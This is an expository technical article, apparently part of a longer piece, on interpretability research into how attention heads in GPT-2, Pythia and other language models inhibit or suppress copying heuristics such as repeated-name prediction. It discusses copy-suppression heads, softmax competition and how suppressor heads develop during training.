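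Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single head lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These drops are modest, but each deletion left the other three heads and 63 components of the same head in place. Merullo and colleagues also tried keeping only one component per S-Inhibition Head. The inhibition score was still about 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring components, but 0.04 when they kept the components with the largest singular values. The four highest-scoring components therefore preserve a little under half of the steering, and the rest depends on other components.

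In a scaling experiment, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with multiples of the vector that its component 1 writes, using 100 prompts with Mary first and 100 with John first. Negative multiples moved head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and positive multiples moved it away from the second, regardless of which name came first. The inserted vector contained no information about the names in the prompt, so it acted purely as a position signal. Randomly chosen heads and other components did not have this effect. The two name orders had to be analyzed separately because the inhibition score rose for one and fell for the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that averages can hide opposing effects of this kind.

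*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which patching a single direction changes the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. To check for it, Merullo and colleagues exchanged the signal between prompts that differed minimally. This removed 97.5% of the average logit difference but switched the favoured name on only 35% of prompts. The earlier paper's optimised direction removed 111.5% and switched the name on 45.1% of prompts, while its baseline reached −8% and 0%. The one-dimensional signals can erase the average preference for Mary, but they usually do not reverse it. Wang and colleagues removed 128% of the logit difference by inverting the position signal in the heads' full outputs.

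The mechanism also appears in Pythia-160M, an open model similar in size to GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues found one S-Inhibition Head there, 6.6, which influences a mover head, 9.5, mainly through a single component.

### Competition inside the attention softmax

So far, "inhibition" has meant that the movers attend less to John. But attention weights come from a softmax, which makes them depend on each other. If sⱼ is the score for position j, the weight is

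aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where sⱼ = q · kⱼ / 8

Here q is the head's query, kⱼ is the key at position j, and 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. The weights sum to one, so John's weight can fall either because his score falls or because Mary's rises.

A made-up example has three positions: Mary, John and a neutral word such as "store". Without the S-Inhibition signal, John has the highest score. The signal either lowers John's score by 3 or raises Mary's by 3.

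| | Mary's score | John's score | Neutral score | Mary's weight | John's weight | Neutral weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Signal lowers John | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Signal raises Mary | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Both signals move most of the attention from John to Mary. The inhibition score rises from −0.42 to 0.58 when John's score falls and to 0.75 when Mary's score rises, so an increase doesn't show which signal acted. The neutral word's weight distinguishes the two cases, because it rises from 0.09 to 0.24 when John's score falls and drops to 0.02 when Mary's score rises.

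The deciding measurement is John's score minus the neutral word's score, with and without the S-Inhibition signal. If this difference is lower with the signal, the signal inhibits attention to John. If it stays the same while Mary's score rises relative to the neutral word, John has only lost a competition. As with logits, John's raw score is not enough on its own. Researchers who have saved only the weights can still make the comparison, since

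ln(a_John / a_neutral) = s_John − s_neutral

The S-Inhibition Heads may lower one name's attention score and raise the other's at the same time. They change the query, and a change Δq alters the score for each key kⱼ by Δq · kⱼ / 8. If the keys of the first and second names point in opposite directions along the position signal, a single Δq has both effects. The scaling experiments are consistent with this, but they show only how the two names' scores change relative to each other.

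The distinction matters because both cases would count as upstream inhibition under the previous section's measurements, since the movers' write to John falls and the interaction is positive in each. In the second case, however, John's score is as high as it was without the signal. He is still outweighed, but earlier in the model, and the movers' write to him shrinks because the softmax makes attention weights sum to one. Blocking attention to Mary's position would distinguish the two cases. John would then get a weight of 0.27 if the signal had lowered his score, or 0.88, the same as he would get without the signal, if it had only raised Mary's.

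### What the published scores show

Neither of the two main papers reports this comparison. Wang and colleagues give the movers' attention weights on the two names, and Merullo and colleagues' inhibition score is a difference between two such weights. Even so, the signal is usually described as an instruction not to attend to a name. For example, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* sums up the signal's main part as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position".

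The best evidence on the scores themselves points at least partly the other way. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used the singular value decomposition of each mover head's combined query and key matrix to split its score for the name it attended to, normally Mary on this task, into terms. They found that S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 were among the earlier heads that contributed to the large positive terms. Removing such contributions at the mover's input lowered its score for that name.

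So these heads do raise Mary's score, but they may also lower John's. Franco and Crovella traced only positive contributions, and only where a head put more than half its attention on one token, so a signal that lowered John's score would not appear in their trace. They also observed that a few strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token, but left these for later work. Without a neutral word for comparison, we also cannot rule out that part of the change affects all positions equally.

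Attention scores are also an imperfect guide to whether a heuristic was inhibited or only outweighed. In one set of these experiments, on head 9.6, the scores fell as expected, but the model's performance on the task improved.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a later method that takes the softmax into account. The method removes candidate signals until a head's attention weight on the chosen token drops below a threshold, so a signal can qualify by raising that token's score or by lowering another token's. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 received very different signals at END depending on which name came first.

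Franco and colleagues give the example "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where Kelly is correct. Four heads marked Kelly with a feature that the researchers describe as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 wrote the same feature at END. Head 9.9 attended to Kelly because the two matched. This match would raise Kelly's score, although Franco and colleagues say that 8.6 suppresses Jack in this way. When the correct name came first, it could not be the second item, and 9.9 used more general cues about sentence structure.

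Language models wrote the descriptions of these features after reading texts in which each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive. Their method calculates how much each signal adds to the score of every position, so the same calculation could supply the missing comparison.

Another existing measure that comes close is relative attention, which Franco and Crovella define in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* as a head's preference for one token over the average of all the others. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so each token is compared with 13 others. Suppose the measure is applied to pre-softmax scores. If the score for the first John fell by 3, its relative attention would also fall by 3. If Mary's score rose by 3 instead, the relative attention for the first John would fall by only 3/13, or about 0.23. Any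 version of the test needs some care in choosing the neutral token. Franco and Crovella note that heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to copy, so an average over several ordinary words is probably a safer reference.

It is also unclear how far the GPT-2 account carries over to other models. Franco and colleagues grouped circuits from 3,000 prompts by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by name order, and Pythia-160M's grouped by the wording of the sentence. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from 2024, neither name order nor wording divided the circuits cleanly.

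### When one head gives both answers

The double ablation from the previous section does not work here because the copying heuristic H and the task circuit C share three heads, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over much of the copying when those heads are ablated.

A better approach is to split each mover's output by source position. The output is a weighted sum over positions, so the terms from John's two positions can count as the heuristic and the term from Mary's position as part of the task circuit. H's own write is then the part of the mover's write to John's logit that comes from John's positions. To ablate H, one can delete those terms and leave the other attention weights unchanged.

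This split lets us measure how much of a reversal comes from released inhibition and how much from lost support. Suppose full attention to a name adds 10 to its logit. In the example where the signal lowers John's score, removing the signal takes the logit difference from about 5.8 to −4.2. John's rise accounts for 58% of that fall and Mary's loss for 42%. Where the signal raises Mary's score, the difference falls from 7.5 to −4.2, and the shares are 47% and 53%. Released inhibition and lost support both result from the same shift in attention, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the reversal.

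The movers in GPT-2 small may have no preference for John when there is no signal, although the made-up example gave him the higher score in that case. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted has no constant term, so it predicts a tie when both signals are absent. In the two conditions with random names, the logit differences of 2.45 and −1.96 average to about 0.25, slightly in Mary's favour. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the component with the largest singular value in each S-Inhibition Head, head 9.9 divided its attention almost equally between Mary and the first John.

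None of these experiments removes the signal cleanly, but their results agree. In the table of six conditions, John wins only when the inserted position signal is inverted, which steers the movers towards him. An inhibited heuristic would return without such misdirection. In the path-patching experiment, where the altered prompts repeat no name, Wang and colleagues describe a fall in the logit difference, not a change of sign. Removing the S-Inhibition signal therefore increases the copying of John but may leave the two names roughly level, which would not count as a return of the heuristic.

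Misdirection can also cause errors in ordinary use. In most of the errors Zhang and colleagues examined, the steering signal itself favoured the wrong name.

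## Suppression written directly into the logits

The S-Inhibition Heads act on copying before it produces any output. Other attention heads act afterwards, subtracting from the logit of the token that the copying heads promote without changing the copying heads themselves. The best-studied example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues analysed in *Copy Suppression*.

### Copy suppression in three steps

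Take the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Head 10.7 takes part as follows:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that is already in the prompt, here "love".
2. At "and", where the model makes its prediction, head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

*All's Fair in Love and Love* (2023), the researchers' own summary of their work, reports that the model continued with "love and love" when they ablated the head. So copying returned after the loss of a component known to lower the copied word's logit, not to support "war".

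To see how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step. A word from the prompt had to be among the model's ten most likely predictions just before head 10.7, it had to be one of the two words the head attended to most, and it had to be among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions.

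Head 10.7 suppresses a copied word whether or not the word is wrong. In the naming task, the Name Mover Heads predict Mary, who is in the prompt, so head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had therefore already listed it, together with head 11.10, as a Negative Name Mover Head. Ablating 10.7 removes its suppression of a wrong answer in the sentence about love, but of the right answer in the naming task. On ordinary text, the head's direct effect hurts the model's predictions almost as often as it helps them, although it lowers the loss on average.

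### Evidence from the weights

One can check steps 2 and 3 without running the model on any prompt. Let e(i) be the vector that represents token i after the first MLP layer. McDougall and colleagues use e(i) instead of the original embedding because later layers seem to rely on e(i). Deleting the original embedding after the first MLP layer lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

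If head 10.7 attends only to token i, it changes the logit of token t by

e(i) · W_V · W_O · u(t)

apart from the scaling in the final normalisation. Doing this for every pair of tokens gives a square table with about 50,000 columns, one for each token the head could attend to. The diagonal entry of a column is the token's effect on its own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, this was among the ten most negative entries in the column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. So almost whatever word the head attends to, it lowers that word. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "that".

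This calculation covers an idealised case, so the researchers also looked at real text. They measured the head's output for pairs of positions where its attention weight was above 10%. In 78.24% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The token lowered most was often closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

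The same kind of table describes where the head attends. Suppose the residual stream at the current position contains only u(i), the direction that raises the logit of token i. The attention score for an earlier token j is then proportional to

u(i) · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · e(j)

In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry was the largest, meaning that a prediction of token i draws more attention to token i than to any other token in the vocabulary. When the researchers replaced u(i) with e(i), the match became much weaker, so the head responds more to the word the model is about to produce than to the word it has just read. This comparison matters because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the original result could have come from a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word.

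### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weights show that the head can do this, but not how much of its effect comes from it. To find out, the researchers removed everything else the head does and measured how much of its effect remained.

They started from the vectors that the head moves from each earlier token to the current position. They kept only the part of each vector that lies along its token's own output direction, and only where this part lowered the token's logit. Then they replaced the earlier tokens' contributions with averages, except for the 5% of tokens that the model predicted most strongly at the current position. The resulting head can only lower the logits of words that the model is already predicting.

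The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p holds the intact model's probabilities for the next token and q those after an ablation. The divergence is zero if nothing changed. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − (average D with the reduced head) / (average D with the head's direct output mean-ablated)

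On OpenWebText, the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. If mean ablation caused an average divergence of 0.100, the reduced head would cause about 0.023. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it uses preserved 95.2%. On the 1% of predictions that mean ablation damaged most, the reduced head preserved 88.1%.

The figure depends on the measure. The reduced head recovers 82% of the effect when scored by the average change in loss, but only 45% when scored by the absolute change on each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable, so it doesn't capture some of the head's effect on them. The same restrictions, applied one at a time, also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. Head 10.7 still scored highest, but a score of 50% on this scale would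 be weak evidence of copy suppression.

### Suppression that depends on copying

Fixed and responsive suppression differ in what happens to the suppressor when copying stops. In the naming task, the Name Mover Heads do the copying, and researchers have ablated them many times.

After Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. One reason was that the two negative heads worked against Mary less than before, and head 10.7 even began to contribute slightly in her favour. McDougall and colleagues put a number on this. For each component c after the Name Movers, they measured its direct contribution to Mary's lead in the intact model, x_c, and after the ablation, y_c. The component's share of self-repair is

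(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

A head that went from −1.5 to −0.5 would contribute 1 to the compensation, or 40% if all later components together contributed 2.5. In the experiment, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation. This does not mean that they had been cancelling 39% of the copying, or that they restored 39% of the lost logit difference. Most of the rest came from heads that started copying Mary themselves.

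Something other than the loss of copying could have caused the weakening. To check, the researchers left the Name Movers in place and changed only what the negative heads received from them, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Both negative heads then stopped attending more to Mary than to the first John. The difference in attention weight dropped to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

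This is good evidence that the suppression is responsive, at least in its effect on the difference between the names. A head that divides its attention evenly may still lower both names a little whether or not anything copies them, and that part of the suppression would be fixed. The even split may also explain the change of sign in head 10.7. John occurs twice, so a head that gives equal weight to Mary and the first John, and some weight to the second, would lower John's logit more than Mary's.

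Ahmad and colleagues found the same dependence by varying a component's signal instead of removing it. They changed the signal in steps from its original value to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the contributions of later components mostly followed straight lines. If these components compensated only once damage had occurred, their contributions should have stayed level at first and then jumped. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal settings predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of the range. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in proportion to its strength. In GPT-2 small's naming circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads within reach fitted a line, and all seven heads opposed the signal.

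On this account, the intact model suppresses all the time, and ablation removes what was being suppressed. But the slope alone does not identify a suppressor, because a backup head that copies "Mary" less when the Name Movers copy it more has a slope of the same sign.

### What head 10.7 reads

Intervening on the input to head 10.7 showed that the simplest account of its mechanism is wrong. In that account, the head reads u(Mary), the direction in the residual stream that raises Mary's logit, and attends to Mary in proportion. *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that the team believed this for a long time because all their early experiments fitted it.

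On OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each earlier word using only the part of the residual stream along that word's output direction. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Adding the directions of related words, along with a scale and an offset fitted for every token, raised this to 61%.

The naming task gave a similar result. The difference between the head's attention scores for Mary and for John is a sum of terms, the largest of which came from Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9. The researchers split each mover's output into a part along u(Mary) and a perpendicular part, which has no direct effect on the Mary logit. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more for both movers. The part along u(Mary) also has an effect, because adding more of it to the head's query increased attention to Mary. But the head responds to at least one other thing, which nobody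 has yet identified.

Ablating a copying head's whole output is a better test of whether suppression is responsive than erasing only u(Mary) from that output. Erasing u(Mary) removes the direct write to the Mary logit but may leave much of the signal that triggers suppression. If it does, the suppressor will seem less dependent on copying than it is.

### Why the heuristic's own activation can mislead

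Information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers, so for a fixed prompt, ablating head 10.7 cannot change layers 0 to 9 or the other heads in layer 10. If the components that copy "love" are there, their attention weights and output vectors will be identical with and without head 10.7, whether or not it suppresses "love". A researcher who measured only the heuristic's own activation would find no change and report, without evidence, that nothing had inhibited it.

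Ablating the head raises the logit of "love" relative to an unrelated word's, which shows that the head is a suppressor. The double ablation from the earlier worked example can then show whether the suppression is responsive.

One suppressor can also compensate for the loss of another. Head 11.10 responds to the prediction left after head 10.7 has acted. When 10.7 is ablated, the copied word is predicted more strongly, so 11.10 subtracts more. McDougall and colleagues could explain up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect this way. Ablating only one of the two heads therefore understates how much they suppress together, and a small rise in the copied word's logit does not show that suppression was weak.

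Negation is a contrasting case, in which the heuristic's own activation does change. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that ignores "not" wrongly answers "Madrid". Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers that had been correct without "not" stayed the same when it was added.

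Yoon and colleagues then examined cases in which four open models did change their answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attended less to "Spain" when the question was negative, so they contributed less to "Madrid". Other heads attended more to "the capital of", and some MLP neurons promoted alternatives such as "Paris". When the researchers subtracted the average change that negation causes at the last position in a middle layer, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases.

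In these models, a test of the retrieval heads' own activation would correctly show inhibition, in the sense that the heads write less. As with the S-Inhibition Heads, the evidence is attention weights, which don't show whether the score for "Spain" fell or the scores for other words rose. The alternatives also gained support, so "Madrid" returns both because "Paris" loses support and because retrieval recovers.

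### Negative heads in other models

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is an unusually clear case. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the test of where heads attend on GPT-2 Medium, two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly lowered the correct name's logit directly. They found weaker examples in the Pythia models. Larger models such as Llama contain many heads that tend to directly lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, but none fitted the simple description as well as 10.7.

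Unlike head 10.7, some heads in other models suppress the heuristic's answer on the naming task itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium appears to lower the repeated name's logit directly, without disturbing the heads that copy the correct name. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads in three sizes of Pythia that help lower the repeated name's logit, and traced them back through training. In both cases, losing the head would make John more likely even if no copying head changed. Only the double ablation would show whether that suppression is responsive.

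General suppression of copying can easily be mistaken for suppression of a specific error. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues conclude this about heads that favour stored facts over contradictory statements in the prompt, because strengthening those heads can also inhibit correct facts.

Evidence from newer models is more ambiguous. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Accuracy was close to that, although the researchers could read letter counts from the models' activations. They copied components' outputs from one prompt into another with a different count and found that MLP layers near the end, and sometimes attention heads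 in the final layer, worked against the correct count.

The paper describes this as active suppression. But its score was the correct count's logit minus the average of the other two, so a component could score negative either by lowering the correct "3" or by raising "1". The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time. A late layer that favours "1" regardless of the word would explain the negative scores without suppressing the correct count, which would only be outweighed. Measuring each count's logit against that of an unrelated token would help distinguish the two explanations.

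Negative heads are also easy to overlook, because methods that search for the components behind a correct answer may discard those that oppose it. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) lists the recovery of both heads 10.7 and 11.10 as an advantage of its method over ACDC, an earlier automated search. A researcher who relies on a circuit without its suppressors may assume by default that a heuristic returned because the competing answer lost support.

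### Illegal digits in a Sudoku model

The clearest recent measurement of released suppression comes from a model trained on Sudoku rather than ordinary language. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step puzzle solutions. Each token places one digit in one cell, and the model filled in 98.4% of cells correctly on new puzzles. A digit is illegal in a cell if it already occurs in the same row, column or 3 × 3 box.

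Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes. According to direct logit attribution, these heads lower the logits of digits already present in the units they cover and raise those of missing digits. The researchers mean-ablated three of these heads at the end of the puzzle's clues. For each head, they measured the average change in the logits of illegal placements, both in the units it covers and in units of the same type that it does not cover.

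| Units the head covers | Change in its own units | Change in control units |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The logits of illegal digits rose after ablation, which would not have happened if the heuristic had only been outweighed. The control units show that this was not a general upward shift. The rise and the direct writes against digits already present make output suppression the most likely of the four mechanisms.

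The measured rise does not rule out upstream inhibition, because it combines direct and indirect effects. The three heads are in layers 4 to 6, numbered from one, so ablating them could also change what later layers compute. Comparing the rise with the size of each head's direct write to the logits would show how much of it is due to later components.

The experiment also cannot show whether the suppression is fixed or responsive. Testing that would require finding a component that promotes illegal digits, ablating it, and checking whether the heads still subtract as much. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not identify such a component. The heads' behaviour depends on which digits are on the board, and the suppression would be fixed if they lower a digit whether or not another component promotes it. But Kniazev and Fijalkow do not establish what determines where the heads attend, and attention is what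 makes suppression responsive in head 10.7.

Part of the rise may also come from mean ablation itself. These heads raise missing digits and lower present ones, so their average output over many puzzles may favour a digit that is illegal in the current puzzle. Mean ablation would then add support for that digit as well as remove suppression. The published figures also don't include a comparison with the correct digit in the same cell. Neurons in this model's last layer raise the logits of all nine digits of a cell by about 3 when only one is possible, so logits within a cell can move together without changing which digit is highest. The figures are changes in logits and don't show how often the ablated model placed an illegal digit.

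## Copying and its suppression during training

A finished model contains both a heuristic and whatever opposes it, so researchers have to ablate one to see the other. They can also study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, because one of the two may develop first. Dahiya and Blondin did this for the naming task and found that the model began copying the repeated name before it developed the attention head that most strongly opposes this copying.

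### An early preference for the repeated name

The main experiments use Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. Forced-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which Mary's logit is higher than John's, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. Pythia models start near that level, fall well below it early in training, and later climb to nearly 100%. Dahiya and Blondin call the lowest point the floor.

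| Model | Training step at the floor | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference at the floor | Logit difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | 3.093 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | 3.226 |

Training lasts 143,000 steps, so the dip comes very early. The models were not getting worse in general, as the 160M model's prediction loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, a period that includes both the floor and the recovery. Nine other training runs, which differed in random seed, data order or initial parameters, had an average floor of 27.7%. The 160M model preferred the correct name in only one of 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar.

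The early model still rarely produces either name. At the 160M floor, the most likely next token was something else on 98.67% of prompts.

To locate the harmful information, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with its value from a prompt that has a third name there. At the 160M floor, this raised the logit difference by 0.953, enough to put Mary ahead on average. After training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.123. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects (+0.920 and −4.126), so the effects came from removing the original information rather than from adding another name. This information hurts the early model's performance, but the trained model needs it to choose Mary.

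### Replacing the copying heads with an average

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the attention heads responsible. On a separate set of prompts, they replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement raised both the correct name's probability and the three-name margin. In the released 160M model, 21 of 144 heads met both criteria. They fixed this selection before measuring its effect on new prompts.

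Dahiya and Blondin inserted a control mean for each head, which is the head's average output at END over prompts in which no name repeats. The average covers many names in both orders, so it does not carry the name from any one prompt. The simplest test would insert the heads' outputs from another prompt, but those outputs may carry a name that competes with John, and the score could then improve even if the loss of copying had no effect. The control prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts.

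The logit difference improved at every floor when the selected heads' outputs were replaced with control means. The "retrained" model in the table has the same design as Pythia-160M, but its checkpoints around the floor are only 50 steps apart.

| Model at its floor | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained 160M | 12 | +0.180 | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |
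| Pythia-160M | 21 | +0.804 | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | +0.285 | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | +0.381 | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |

The three-name margin helps identify cases where the logit difference improves but the model is no closer to ranking the correct name first. Suppose the logits of Mary, John and Alice, who is not in the prompt, go from 10, 11 and 9 to 10, 8 and 11. The logit difference between Mary and John rises from −1 to +2, but the margin stays at −1 because Mary's logit has not changed and Alice's is now 11. The margin's intervals include zero for the retrained and 1B models, partly because each model's test used only three or four sentence templates.

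Dahiya and Blondin also built 200 comparison sets from other heads in the same layers whose attention patterns and output sizes were similar to those of the selected heads. On a new set of prompts, replacing the selected heads in Pythia-160M improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing any comparison set improved it by at most 0.056. In the retrained model, replacing the best comparison set improved it almost as much as replacing the selected heads (0.316 versus 0.319).

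### Changing the name that the heads read

Substituting a control mean removes everything a head does in response to the repetition, so the experiment above does not show whether the heads raise John's logit by copying or in some other way. Dahiya and Blondin therefore kept the words of the test prompt the same and replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there.

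In Pythia-160M, John's logit fell by 2.025 and the new name's rose by 2.257. The other three models showed the same pattern, with falls of 0.36 to 0.73 and rises of 0.42 to 0.75. The heads' contribution follows whichever name they receive, which is good evidence of copying.

In all four models, two mentions of a name together raised its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects (1.052 less in Pythia-160M). This counts against the explanation that the model gives a name a bonus for appearing in both places, which would make the combined effect larger than the sum. The evidence also counts against the explanation that a single direction in the residual stream marks the name as repeated and causes the error. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction that distinguished repeated from new names, but it does not seem to cause the error, because subtracting it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to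 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%.

### A suppressor that develops later

In the trained models, Dahiya and Blondin again replaced the heads' outputs one at a time, now with each head's average over the test prompts built from the same template. They selected the head whose replacement reduced Mary's lead most (head 8.9 in Pythia-160M) and followed it back through the checkpoints.

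| Training step | Attention from END to the second "John" | Direct write to John |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The direct write is the projection of the head's output onto John's output direction. Dahiya and Blondin do not describe dividing it by the final normalisation's scale factor, so a direct write of −6.22 may not lower John's logit by 6.22. Still, the head was almost inactive when the model was most wrong and became strongly active within the next thousand steps. The corresponding heads in the larger models were also nearly inactive when those models were most wrong. By the end of training, their attention to the second "John" had risen from 0.062 to 0.336 in the 410M model and from 0.014 to 0.527 in the 1B model.

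An older study gives coarser timing. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that name-copying heads and copy suppression heads both appear in Pythia models after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the dip in the 160M model reaches its floor at about 4.2 billion. Both kinds of head therefore appear around the dip, but the range is too wide to show which came first.

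Dahiya and Blondin got a clearer answer from the retrained model, where they applied one test to two fixed groups of heads: the copying heads from the floor and 15 suppressing heads from the end of training. The copying group was measurably harmful from step 1,800, but the suppressing group was not reliably helpful until step 6,000.

The suppressor also developed late in two separately trained GPT-2 models, though it was a different head in each. At step 1,500, when both models gave the repeated name the higher logit, replacing the head that later became the suppressor changed the logit difference by only about 0.002. After training, replacing that head lowered the difference by 1.928 in one model and 1.506 in the other.

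### Transplanting the mature head

If the floor exists partly because the model lacks the suppressor, adding it should help. Dahiya and Blondin copied the trained suppressor's query, key, value and output parameters into the same head of the floor model, a method they call parameter transplantation. The rest of the floor model kept its early parameters, and the transplanted head computed its output from the floor model's own activations.

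In Pythia-160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. The share of the gap between the floor and the trained model that this closes is

(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35.3%

The transplant closed 67.9% of the gap at 410M and 40.5% at 1B. Accuracy reached 68.7%, 89.3% and 81.0% in the three models, in order of size.

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead closed between −4.7% and 10.7% of the gap, so transplanting trained parameters does not help at every head. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 at the 160M floor still left the logit difference at −0.535 and accuracy at 36.3%, so the early head was not a weak version of the later one. Training changed where the head attends and what it writes.

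Part of the remaining gap reflects missing support for Mary. At 410M, Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name, which raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%.

### Removing the suppressor from the trained model

The reverse experiment is closest to the question of a returning heuristic. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced head 8.9 in the trained 160M model with its average, the logit difference fell from 3.790 to 1.131. Accuracy was still 77.7%, so John scored higher than Mary on 22.3% of prompts. At 410M, the difference fell from 3.093 to 1.337, and John scored higher on 10.0% of prompts. At 1B, it fell from 3.226 to 1.634, and John scored higher on 0.7%.

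When the trained 160M model loses its main suppressor, the heuristic's answer returns on a minority of prompts, but the model still prefers Mary on average. Its logit difference is also still 1.88 higher than the floor model's. Other changes during training must account for that gap, such as more support for Mary, further suppressors or weaker copying.

The head's output points strongly against John's logit, so output suppression is the natural interpretation. However, the published result for this test gives only the 2.659 fall in the logit difference, not the change in each name's logit. Some of the fall could come from Mary's logit, if later components that raise it depend on head 8.9.

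Head 8.9 could also inhibit copying by reducing what later copying heads write. Of the 21 copying heads found at the floor of Pythia-160M, 14 are in layers 2 to 8, so removing head 8.9 cannot affect them on the same prompt. The other seven are in layers 9 to 11 and could be affected. Measuring those seven heads' direct writes to John, relative to an unrelated name, with and without head 8.9 would show whether it inhibits them.

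Dahiya and Blondin's experiments show that copying existed before its main suppressor, and they give strong evidence that this suppressor writes against the copied name. They do not report whether the trained model's copying heads become more active when the suppressor is removed.

It is also unknown whether this suppression responds to copying, as that of head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. The closest test replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output from a prompt without a repeated name, and head 8.9's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Head 8.9 therefore depends partly on early information about the repetition, but the copying heads may use the same information. Head 8.9 could be responding to the repeated name itself, whether or not anything copies it.

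### What became of the copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin tested the original copying heads again later in training. The effect of replacing them with control means was much smaller by then, and the replacement no longer consistently favored the answer "Mary". In a related test on the released 160M model, the group of heads went from harmful to helpful.

This is evidence against the simplest form of outweighing. If these heads still copied John at full strength and Mary just had more support, replacing them should increase support for Mary about as much as it did at the floor. But a smaller effect has at least three other possible explanations. The heads may have stopped copying John, another component may now inhibit them, or a suppressor that responds to their output may cancel most of it and weaken when they are replaced.

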